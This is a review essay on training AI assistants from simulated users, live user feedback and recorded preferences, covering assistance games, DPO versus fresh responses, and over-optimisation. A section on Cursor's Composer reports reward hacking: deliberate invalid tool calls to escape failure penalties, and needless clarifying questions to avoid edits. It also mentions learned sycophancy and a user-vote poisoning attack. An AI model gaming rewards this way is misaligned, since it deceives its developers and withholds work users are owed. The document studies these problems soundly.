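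One example shows the effect of the multi-turn reward. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words using a particular Python library. The untrained model immediately writes code that also removes punctuation and common words, without checking whether the user wants this, and never produces a correct version. The trained model first asks what the user needs. A judge that scores immediate helpfulness rates the first reply higher because it looks complete. The multi-turn reward is higher for the question, because the simulated user answers it and the code that follows passes every test.

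The simulated user was GPT-4o-mini with instructions, and the assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The trained assistant scored 16.5% on hard maths problems and passed 13% of coding problems, compared with 12.5% and 11% for the same model without the training but with a prompt telling it to ask questions. A judge's rating of interactivity rose much more, by 46% on average, but training had rewarded interactivity directly.

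In the human study, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants, over at least eight exchanges. They didn't know which assistant they had. The trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained one. Of those who used the trained assistant, 57% rated their document "very good", compared with 39% of those who used the untrained one. As the conversation went on, ratings of the trained assistant rose and ratings of the untrained one fell. One participant complained that the untrained assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

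This is real evidence, and it came from a crude simulator. GPT-4o-mini could not have taught the assistant what these 201 people wanted to write, because it didn't have that information. The assistant seems to have learned to ask instead. This is a modest but useful kind of value learning, since an assistant that can find out what someone wants needs less information about them in advance.

The trained model sometimes asked for clarification unnecessarily. On a set of reading questions, some of them deliberately ambiguous, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16%. But it also answered fewer of the clear questions directly, 72% instead of 90%. Some participants similarly complained that it asked for information they had already given.

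The study compared its model with one that had received no such training, so it can't show how much better practice with real people would have been. Other instructed simulators might also not do as well. Suh and colleagues found no gain with real users from theirs, but they did find one from a simulator fine-tuned on human messages.

### The people in the records

Role-played simulators can do without human data, but most attempts to make simulators more realistic have needed more of it, and more personal data. Starting a simulated conversation with a real opening requires a person's first message, and UserLM uses the whole conversation. RealUserSim and Turing-RL use a particular person's history, and Mimesis uses what people said they were privately thinking. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained to be indistinguishable from a specific person is well suited to impersonating them,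 and suggest watermarks and better detectors as safeguards. A simulator built to protect people from an unfinished assistant can therefore expose the people in its training data to impersonation.

A simulator trained on real conversations also inherits their limits. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, so it responds to a new model's answers as people then responded to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Some groups also barely appear in the data. Zhu and colleagues could identify only 38 of their profiles as belonging to people aged 55 or over, compared with 1,385 for people under 25.

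Simulation therefore moves human contact to an earlier stage. The people in the logs were talking to a released product, so nobody has to face the model's worst early mistakes, which makes training safer. But developers have to keep collecting conversations for the simulator to keep up with how people behave. Naous, Laban and colleagues recommend simulation for finding flaws that affect broad populations, and say that work with experts and specific groups of users is still necessary to understand what is particular to them.

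## The case for learning from live people

Nobody can list everything they want from an assistant before it starts work. People notice some of their requirements only when the assistant violates one, and then they correct it, rephrase the request or give up. Supporters of live contact want models to learn from those moments, and they have a theory of why the moments are valuable, as well as a few experiments and one commercial product that try to use them.

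### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

The theory grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act, assumes they are acting well, and infers what they are trying to achieve. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two faults in this approach. The first is that a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning might adopt coffee as its own goal. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of getting the person what they want. The second, harder problem is that someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. Because the machine only watches, the method leaves no room for the person to explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, or for the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

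Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. In every round, both players see the current state, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ), and aim to maximise its expected total over time, with later rewards counting for less. The reward has no separate term for teaching or learning, but both players earn more if the robot learns θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

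A small example shows how much a question can be worth. The numbers come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, although in their version the person gives a demonstration instead of an answer. A robot makes office supplies for someone who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

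If the robot has to guess, its average estimate of θ is 1/2. Ninety of either item would then be worth 45 on average and the mixed batch 50, so it makes the mixed batch. Now suppose it can first ask which item the person prefers, and the answer reveals which third of the range θ lies in:

- "Staples" means θ averages 1/6, and 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75.
- "No strong preference" means θ averages 1/2, and the mixed batch is worth 50.
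- "Paperclips" means θ averages 5/6, and 90 paperclips are worth 75.

The average is now 66.7, so the question adds 16.7. The robot should ask it unless the delay and annoyance outweigh that gain. Knowing θ exactly would raise the average only to 67.8. A question is useful only if some possible answer would change what the robot does. A further question to someone who has answered "paperclips" would therefore add nothing, because 90 paperclips is the best batch for every θ above 5/9.

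### People act differently when they are teaching

In the original version of the example, the person makes two items while the robot watches. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so working alone she would make two staples. A robot that expects her to act as if alone would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot understands the signal, it makes the mixed batch, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's batch. Under the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas working alone she would do so only at exactly 0.5.

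*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes similar behaviour in a simulated cooking task. Waiting would waste time if the person were cooking alone, but with the robot it is sometimes her best move, because picking up an ingredient is more likely to mislead the robot about which recipe she wants.

Logs of people doing their own work contain little deliberate teaching. Hired raters know they are teaching, but if they rate a fixed batch of answers, they can't see what the model has misunderstood and choose the next example to correct it.

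Most preference training also separates learning from acting, as in RLHF with a fixed reward model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case of their game, in which the robot first learns and then works alone. Once alone, it gets no more information, so the best it can do is act on its average estimate of θ. In 2020, Shah and colleagues compared this kind of reward learning with assistance. They showed that if the person's way of behaving is fixed, the assistance game becomes a planning problem for one player with a hidden goal. A system solving that problem can allow for what it expects to learn later. For example, it can start on the parts of the job that every plausible goal shares and leave the rest until the person has revealed more.

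The theory makes strong assumptions about the person, since the best joint strategy requires both players to coordinate in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is infeasible with real people. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game, in which the assistant sees only what the person does. The paper measures an algorithm's success by how far the pair's total reward falls short of what the best joint strategy would have achieved in hindsight.

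The game also assumes that the person knows θ, but people often discover what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which of several options they preferred. Assistance that allowed for this improved results for most of them, but assistance designed for people who already knew their preferences could leave them worse off than no help. A developer who records someone's early choices and treats them as settled preferences makes the same mistake.

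### An assistant that builds houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to work out the design from the blocks the person places and breaks. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block.

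A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A network predicts which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to explore possible moves.

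The resulting assistant digs out a foundation after the person has marked its outline, a job that requires little knowledge of the finished house. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. It had learned that the person's actions were evidence about the blueprint, although nobody had programmed it to treat a broken block as a correction.

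Sixteen people each built a house four ways: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant fine-tuned to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with an assistant trained by RLHF, which they thought would be hard to apply here. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a rater can't easily judge whether a step left was better than a step up.

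AssistanceZero practised only with a simulated person, so these results don't show that training requires live people. Laidlaw and colleagues built the simulation from 18 recorded sessions with five people. They suggest a similar approach for language models, with a judge model and a simulated user that developers could fine-tune on real chats. CollabLLM's training already resembles this. Assistance games therefore show why an assistant should interact with the person it is helping, but whether it also needs live people during training depends on how well developers can simulate them.

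In Minecraft, the quality of the assistants depended heavily on how well the simulated people imitated real ones. Real people completed 25% of a house in three minutes. Simulated people who only maximised the reward completed about 80% and produced the worst assistants, while those who only copied the recorded actions were too slow, at 9%. Simulated people who combined copying with planning reached 26% and seemed to produce the best assistants. Eighteen sessions were therefore enough to build a useful simulator, although people building a house from a blueprint are probably much easier to predict than people in conversation.

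The simulation also had an advantage over live training because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the blueprint, so the computer could check every block against it. When a real person asks for advice, the developer has no copy of θ to score the answer against and has to treat what the person says or does next as evidence of θ.

### Which words the user objected to

The simplest evidence is the user's next message. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which trains on users' follow-ups, gives each token in the model's reply a score:

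score = log( p(token | conversation, follow-up) / p(token | conversation) )

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the reply. In the earlier example, a user who wanted only YES or NO complained about the reply "YES, water is wet". Suppose the model gives the comma a probability of 0.8 without the complaint in its input and 0.08 with it. The comma's score is log 0.1, or −2.3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that token scores +0.6. The complaint therefore counts against the extra words but not the correct answer, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply.

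The method needs no rule for deciding which messages are feedback. If the user moves on and asks for 27 times 4, seeing that question in advance would hardly have changed the model's earlier reply, so the scores stay close to zero. But the model must be able to understand a complaint, and the weaker models improved less or got worse on some tasks.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extracted about 50,000 exchanges from their 14,000 real conversations. Training on them raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model rates a model's answers above those of a reference model. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on a set of hard maths and coding prompts. The two Olmo models improved by about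 one point on AlpacaEval.

These gains are modest, but a further test shows that they came from the users' reactions. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those replies came from older, weaker models and had disappointed users, but the newer model still learned something useful from the users' objections.

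The experiment is stronger evidence for learning from human reactions than for learning from live contact. The logged replies came from other models, so the training could not include users' objections to anything the Qwen models had started doing. In the personalisation tests, the model received immediate reactions to its own latest replies, but from simulated users. It beat its untrained version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted.

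Those simulated users were also unusually good at giving feedback. They were instructed to comment very briefly and only on the preferences in their profile. Real users change the subject and may encourage misleading or unsafe replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that such encouragement could gradually steer a model that keeps learning from these users.

### How noisy ordinary feedback is

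Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, measured how often real users give usable feedback. They had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat:

| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback or clarification | 26.51% |
| The same request repeated | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

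About a quarter of messages contain some feedback, and corrections outnumber praise by 21 to 1. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages are further attempts with feedback. That is a lot of information, but it comes mostly from people who were dissatisfied and continued the conversation. The logs don't show whether a user who left had gotten what they needed or had given up.

Even a message with feedback can be hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues count "Could you provide more details?" as a sign of dissatisfaction, but the person may have liked a short answer and become curious. Training on that message can teach the model to give everyone more detail. Other users add a requirement they forgot the first time, and training on their messages can teach the model to meet a requirement it had no way of knowing.

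Their main method has a model rewrite the disappointing reply using the user's feedback, then trains it by DPO to prefer the rewrite. On a test that used other conversations by WildChat users, this added only 2.5 points without a quality filter and 23.4 with one. On standard benchmarks, it added 3.3 points without the filter and 17.7 with it. The filter includes a reward model, which discards any rewrite that scores lower than the original reply. So a method meant to replace annotators' judgements with natural reactions depended heavily on a model of what makes a good answer.

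In another comparison, Jin and colleagues repeated the procedure but had the model write its second attempt without seeing the user's comments. On the overall score in the WildChat test, the untrained model scored 32.5, the version trained without comments 46.3, and the version trained with comments 52.0. Users' comments added 5.7 points, and most of the improvement came from the rest of the procedure. On AlpacaEval, the comments added only half a point. This is roughly what we would expect if they mainly taught the model what these users wanted rather than how to answer well in general.

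In the WildChat test, a model judged the answers by predicting what each user would prefer. Ten human participants also compared answers, and preferred the model trained on rewrites to the untrained model 72.6% of the time. Their comparison didn't include the version that had ignored the comments, so the 5.7-point figure comes from the judge model alone.

Jin and colleagues also added noise to their data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they kept the users' messages but replaced the assistant's replies with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B. A user's complaint about one reply could therefore follow a different reply that the user had never seen. Training on live reactions would avoid this mismatch. The researchers expect it to bring "major gains" over their fixed data, but they haven't tested this.

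Training on a few exchanges from each of 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users. A developer who can recruit only a few live testers may learn those testers' habits in detail but miss what other people want.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found their method less sensitive to noise. Their main dataset was 3% of WildChat, chosen for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval when trained on a random sample of the same size, by 1.4 points instead of 2.6, but it lost 0.6 on the hard maths and coding prompts. The two papers use different tests, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable, but in both, unfiltered feedback helped a little and filtering helped more.

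### Cursor's live loop

In Cursor's five-hour training cycle for Composer, real customers react to the current model's own work, so the cycle combines what those experiments kept separate. Each cycle uses billions of tokens of customer interactions.

Cursor could already simulate much of a programmer's working environment, and it still trains Composer mainly in simulation. According to Jackson and colleagues, the user is the hardest part to simulate, much harder than the computer that runs the commands. They think simulating users is promising but say it unavoidably introduces errors, which training on customers avoids.

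The short cycle keeps the feedback up to date, since customers are reacting to the same or nearly the same version that the company is about to update. But Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say they need large batches to see any progress. A company with few customers would wait longer for enough data, so it would update the model from their feedback less often.

Kept edits rose and dissatisfied messages fell by only 2–3%, but Composer had already been trained extensively, and response times also fell by 10.3%. The figures show that training with live users worked, but the company didn't report a comparison with the same amount of extra training in simulation, so it's unclear how much of the gain required live people.

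### When users can catch a model cheating

Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing the work. In one case, Cursor was discarding any example with an invalid tool call (a command the model issues to read files or run programs). Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

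The other exploit resembled good behaviour: Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. In the office-supplies example, a question is worth asking only if the answer could lead to a better batch, and the drawbacks of asking count against it. Under Cursor's reward, Composer could avoid a penalty by putting off the work, even when it had nothing useful to ask. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

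Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real customers are trying to finish something and notice when it isn't done, so each exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". Their two examples only partly support this. Customers supplied the data, but Jackson and colleagues say monitoring revealed the excessive questions, which means staff had to be watching the right statistic. They don't say how they discovered the broken tool calls.

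The argument is more convincing when users can see the result. A programmer soon notices that a file hasn't changed or that a program won't start, but may keep an edit for months without noticing a security hole, and Cursor would count that edit as a success. In their attack on user votes, Hillel and colleagues planted insecure coding habits, which many users would miss. In conversation, users often have even less to check. Someone who receives confident but wrong medical advice may thank the model. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in training raised a similar concern about rewarding what pleases people.

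A simulation may be a better check than a live customer for faults that users can't see. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training a coding assistant on tasks with tests hidden from the simulated user. The assistant's reward would depend on passing those tests, so training would encourage it to fix bugs that the user would never have noticed. This works only if someone can write the tests in advance, which is feasible for many programming tasks but much harder for advice about a career or a marriage.

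## Whether recorded preferences cover what the trained model will do

Recorded preferences are about what an earlier model did, and training is meant to make the new model behave differently. If training barely changes the model, its answers will resemble the ones people judged, but they won't be much better.

The change builds up in small steps. Suppose raters slightly favoured answers that ended with a one-line summary. A reward model fitted to their choices scores such answers higher, so the policy writes more of them. Some have a longer summary, or one at each end, and if these score higher still, later updates make them common too. Eventually the policy may have a habit that hardly any rater saw, so the reward model's score for it is little more than a guess. The RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this drift, but a penalty strong enough to prevent it would also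 prevent most of the learning.

### How thin the record gets

Coverage describes how well a record contains the responses that a trained model will give. Let p be the probability of a response under the trained model, and q its probability under whatever model wrote the responses in the record. The record covers the trained model with constant C if, for every prompt and every response,

p(response) / q(response) ≤ C

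Suppose a style makes up 0.1% of the record but 20% of the trained model's output, a ratio of 0.2 / 0.001 = 200. This ratio is an average over the responses in that style, and at least one of them must have a ratio at or above the average, so C is at least 200. A record of 10,000 judged responses would contain about ten in that style, while 10,000 responses from the trained model would contain about 2,000. To get 2,000 from the old source, a developer would need two million judgements.

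Ten comparisons can easily give the wrong idea of which style raters prefer. If raters prefer the alternative to a given style 60% of the time, that style will still win six or more of its ten comparisons about one time in six. With 2,000 comparisons, it would almost never win a majority. Training makes this worse because it favours whatever scores highest, and a rare style that won most of its few comparisons by chance is more likely to score highly. The habits that grow most in training are therefore more likely than average to be ones the reward model has overrated.

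A ratio of 200 for a style may still overstate the difficulty, because a reward model can generalise. Thousands of judgements about accuracy will help it score an accurate answer in an unfamiliar style. Ratios for single responses are usually much larger, because small shifts in the probabilities of many tokens multiply.

### What the 2024 experiments ruled out

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the best-known comparison of training on fixed responses and training on fresh ones. They used four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons. For each dataset, they trained a large "golden" preference model to stand in for people and relabelled the data with it. Some policies trained directly on the relabelled pairs. Others generated new responses throughout training, which were judged by a smaller preference model fitted to the same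 pairs. Both groups used the same loss, IPO, which is related to DPO.

All the policies learned from the same labels, but at the same distance from the starting model, those that trained on fresh responses generally did better than the others. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets. The lead was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Both groups improved at first and then got worse as they moved further from the starting model.

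Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap:

- **Coverage.** They saved every pair from a run with fresh responses, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them. It received the same examples in a different order, yet on most of the datasets it did little better than a policy trained on the original record. The exception was the chatbot comparisons, where it came close to the run with fresh responses.
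- **Quality.** They built a dataset from the responses of a fully trained, high-scoring policy. Training on it improved the starting model only slightly.
- **Judging skill.** Policies trained on fixed pairs became better at identifying which recorded response had won, but wrote worse responses. The two skills were barely correlated.
- **The loss.** They replaced IPO with simple imitation of the winning response. The gap mostly remained.
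- **Size.** They increased the policies from 770 million parameters to as many as 11 billion. The gap narrowed, but slowly.

The case against coverage was weaker than this list suggests. The shuffled pairs worked about as well as fresh responses with the imitation loss, and they closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks tested when the policies were larger. The largest of these policies was still small by current standards, so the trend with size may be a better guide to today's models than the original result.

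The order of the examples also mattered less than it first appeared. Slight shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only when the examples differed greatly from what the policy was producing at that point in training. The most reliable way to improve a fixed dataset was to have the starting model write at least one response in each pair. A developer who wants a useful record should therefore ask people to judge responses from the model about to be trained, instead of reusing judgements of another model.

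### Where the missing probability goes

Training on fixed pairs made both the winning and losing responses less likely, with the losing ones falling further. This satisfies the DPO or IPO loss, which depends only on the gap between the two, but the lost probability has to go to responses outside the pairs.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, a theoretical paper from the same year, Song, Swamy and colleagues showed how probability can shift to a harmful answer. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model only ever gives A or B, so people compare those two and never see C. If DPO gets the gap between A and B exactly right but sets both implied rewards 0.01 too low, people's comparisons can't reveal the error. With β at 0.1, the error multiplies the probabilities of A and B by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to C, which might be a terrible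 answer.

RLHF with a reward model would catch this, even if the reward model knew nothing about C. The brake compares the current policy with the reference on responses that the current policy writes. As soon as the policy writes C, the comparison produces an enormous penalty, because the reference never would. DPO applies its version of the brake only to responses in the dataset, so C escapes it. (A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty would be large instead of infinite.)

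Song and colleagues proved a general version of this result. DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it finds the best policy, meaning C must be reasonably small for every policy the model could become. RLHF needs only local coverage, which applies the same requirement just to policies within a limited distance of the reference. Local coverage is much easier to meet, but it can still fail because a policy may stay close to the reference on average and yet make a few responses vastly more likely.

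They also built a hybrid method that learns preferences from recorded pairs, as DPO does, but uses fresh responses from the current policy to penalize drift from the starting model. No person or reward model judges these responses. The hybrid still beat DPO on summaries and general chat, so some of the benefit of fresh responses comes from measuring how far the policy has drifted.

### Coverage can improve during training

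These results treated coverage as a fixed property of a dataset. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied how coverage changes when a developer alternates between collecting labels and updating the policy. After the first round, the policy is closer to the best one, so its responses cover the best policy better. Labels on those responses are more informative, and the next update brings the policy closer again.

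Their theorem compares how many labelled pairs a developer needs to bring the policy within an error ε of the target. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the numbers are:

- fixed record: C / ε²
- fresh responses each round: the larger of R² / ε² and C · ln(R / ε)

R limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. For C = 200, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the fixed record needs 20,000 pairs and the fresh rounds need 2,500. Because constants are missing, only the comparison between these numbers is meaningful. Poor coverage multiplies the number of pairs a fixed record needs for a given precision, whereas with fresh rounds it adds pairs mostly at the start, while the policy is still far from its target.

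(The theorem measures coverage by features of the responses, so its C can be much smaller than the largest ratio for a single response.)

Both methods need roughly C labels before they can learn much. If the starting model almost never writes a good answer, a judge who sees only that model's answers has little to reward. The theorem also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge is flawed, the trained model learns the judge's preferences instead of people's, and sampling fresh responses doesn't correct this.

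In the main experiment, a reward model judged responses from Llama-3 8B. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes over a fixed set of responses. With new responses in each of three rounds, it reached 45.4%.

However, fresh responses don't help every model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models with one round of DPO on either recorded responses or the model's own. PairRM, a preference model, labelled both kinds. The table shows the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

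| Model | Before training | After recorded responses | After its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on recorded ones. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from recorded ones, and Phi-2 got slightly worse. But after Zephyr had trained for one round on recorded responses, a second round on its own responses raised its win rate to 33.3%, while a second round on recorded ones raised it only to 23.8%.

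Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs a wide variety of responses to learn what people like, and later needs high-quality ones to refine what it does. This fits Kim and colleagues' theorem, which requires a minimum number of labels, since a weak model's own answers may contain too little worth reinforcing. Current assistants are much stronger than any of these three models, so most of them probably behave more like Llama-3. But a capable model can still be weak at a particular task, and it may then learn more from recorded preferences over varied responses than from its own attempts.

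### How often the responses need refreshing

People could hardly keep up with judging fresh responses if those responses had to come from the latest version of the model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how far the model that writes the responses can lag behind the model being trained before results suffer. They trained Llama-3.1 8B with DPO on WildChat prompts and varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that wrote the responses. A fixed reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt.

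| Responses refreshed | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Before training (no DPO) | 27.3% |
| Never | 53.2% |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6% |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7% |
| Every update | 83.1% |

Refreshing every ten updates gave nearly all the benefit. Waiting 100 updates made training unstable on chat but did no harm on maths problems, where a program could check the answers. The model solved 58.9% of a standard maths test set with a refresh every 100 updates, 58.7% with one at every update, and 53.7% with none.

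Other researchers generate new responses much less often to save computing time. The method in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) uses a version of GRPO adapted to old data and generates new responses only four times in 4,096 updates.

Lanchantin and colleagues gained about 30 points from refreshing, but Kim and colleagues gained only 4. They used different starting models, reward models and training settings, so neither number is a reliable estimate of what another developer would gain. In both cases, a language model also judged the final comparison.

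The chat training had drawbacks that its win rate didn't show. Answers generally grew longer as training went on, because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. The fully refreshed chat model's accuracy on the maths test set also fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Users who asked it for help with maths might have noticed this, but they had no part in the training. Adding maths problems with checkable answers to the training fixed the decline, which suggests that a developer who knows what to measure can sometimes do without users' complaints.

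### Going back to the raters in rounds

Longer answers that score higher without being better are an example of over-optimisation, in which a policy's score on a stand-in for human judgement keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Tang and colleagues could observe the cause because they had a golden model to check the smaller preference model against. The two models agreed less often as the policy moved away from the recorded responses. Having the policy write fresh responses doesn't prevent this, and gives it more chances to find answers that the stand-in overrates.

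One remedy is to have people judge new responses. In the earlier example, about ten of the first 10,000 judged responses were in the new style. If the developer pauses training and has raters judge another 10,000 from the current policy, about 2,000 will be in that style. The ratio drops from 200 to about 1, and a reward model trained on the new labels can correct the mistake. Further training will create new habits, so the developer may have to repeat the process.

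*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well such rounds work. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a large reward model labelled the answers in place of human raters, and a much smaller reward model learned from those labels. The policy then trained against the smaller model for 6,000 steps.

Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, but most of the improvement had come by the third round, and a little remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried. The policies had only 410 million parameters and the labels were simulated, so three rounds may not be enough for a large model and real raters.

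Combining the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest, probably because the old comparisons still show what was wrong with earlier behaviour. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was the most robust choice, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. So if a developer trains for a long time without people and corrects the result only at the end, the correction may not work, and the developer may have to start again from an earlier version.

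Consulting people in rounds is a practical compromise between a fixed record and continuous contact, because it lets the developer supervise the contact. Ye and Benton's method also saves people's time by not consulting them while their stand-in is still accurate.

### How much of the gain needs people

A model's new responses contain no new information about what people want. In the experiments by Tang and by Lanchantin, everything the policy learned about preferences came from labels that existed before training began. New responses helped the policy use those labels better by applying them to its current behavior. A developer can get all of that benefit without giving the model access to people during training.

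Fresh judgements bring a separate gain, which Asghari and colleagues come closest to measuring. Their "offline" baseline already trains on fresh responses, so the other methods they test differ from it mainly by also collecting new choices about the current policy's responses. The best of these methods needed a tenth as many choices as the baseline.

Part of that tenfold saving came from how the best method selected responses to compare, not just from keeping the choices up to date. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair would win. The method then selected the pair on which their predictions varied most. When the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the method selected "positive" and "Neutral". Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have taught the model almost nothing. Selecting comparisons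 well is useful even with a fixed record, but a developer can only ask about a new habit after the model has acquired it.

Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow to a thousandfold, with one million choices being as useful as a billion. They get that figure by extending their curves far beyond the 200,000 choices they tested. They also used a simulated judge, so their results don't account for real raters getting tired, misreading answers or changing their minds. Waiting for real raters would also add delays. With an update after every 64 choices, collecting 20,000 would mean stopping more than 300 times. Larger batches would mean fewer stops but lose some of the gain.

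The evidence suggests that a developer should first make sure the model trains on its own recent responses, which requires no contact with people, and then have any available human raters judge those responses in rounds. None of these experiments measured how much judging in rounds adds when the raters are human.

### The same people, two years later

A record can also go out of date because people change. Kirk and colleagues tested this in PRISM-X by returning to people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset in 2023. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, compared four models:

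- a generic version of Llama 3.1 8B
- the same model trained by DPO on everyone's 2023 ratings (the pooled model)
- a version trained on the same ratings that also learned a short code for each participant (the personalised model)
- an untrained Llama model, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, whose instructions described the participant (the prompted model)

Participants saw only labels such as "Model A". They first sent one message to all four models and chose the best reply. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, usually for about five turns, before ranking and rating them. They did this for four topics: anything they liked, something that reflected their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. The last topic was not part of the 2023 study.

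| Model | Chosen after one reply | Odds of being ranked first, relative to generic | Rating out of 100, relative to generic | Weekly price people would pay, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both models trained on the 2023 ratings beat the generic one, by about the same margin when people discussed their wellbeing as on the other topics. This is a good result for recorded preferences, because the training had none of the benefits described above. It used plain DPO and a personalised variant, both on older models' answers, and nobody judged the new models' answers until training was over.

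Some of the trained models' lead came from writing longer replies. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead, but the pooled model's lead shrank considerably. The training also made the models more sycophantic, which participants rewarded. So the models partly learned from the old record how to win a short comparison, and the way to win one had not changed since 2023.

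The replies were also close in length to the recorded ones. The older models had been told to keep theirs below 50 words, and a reply of 355 characters is only slightly longer. The experiment therefore shows that an old record can improve short conversational answers, but it provides little evidence of how well such a record would guide a model that writes long reports or carries out tasks on a user's computer.

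Between 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Yet when participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Kirk and colleagues also sorted the statements into themes, and only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

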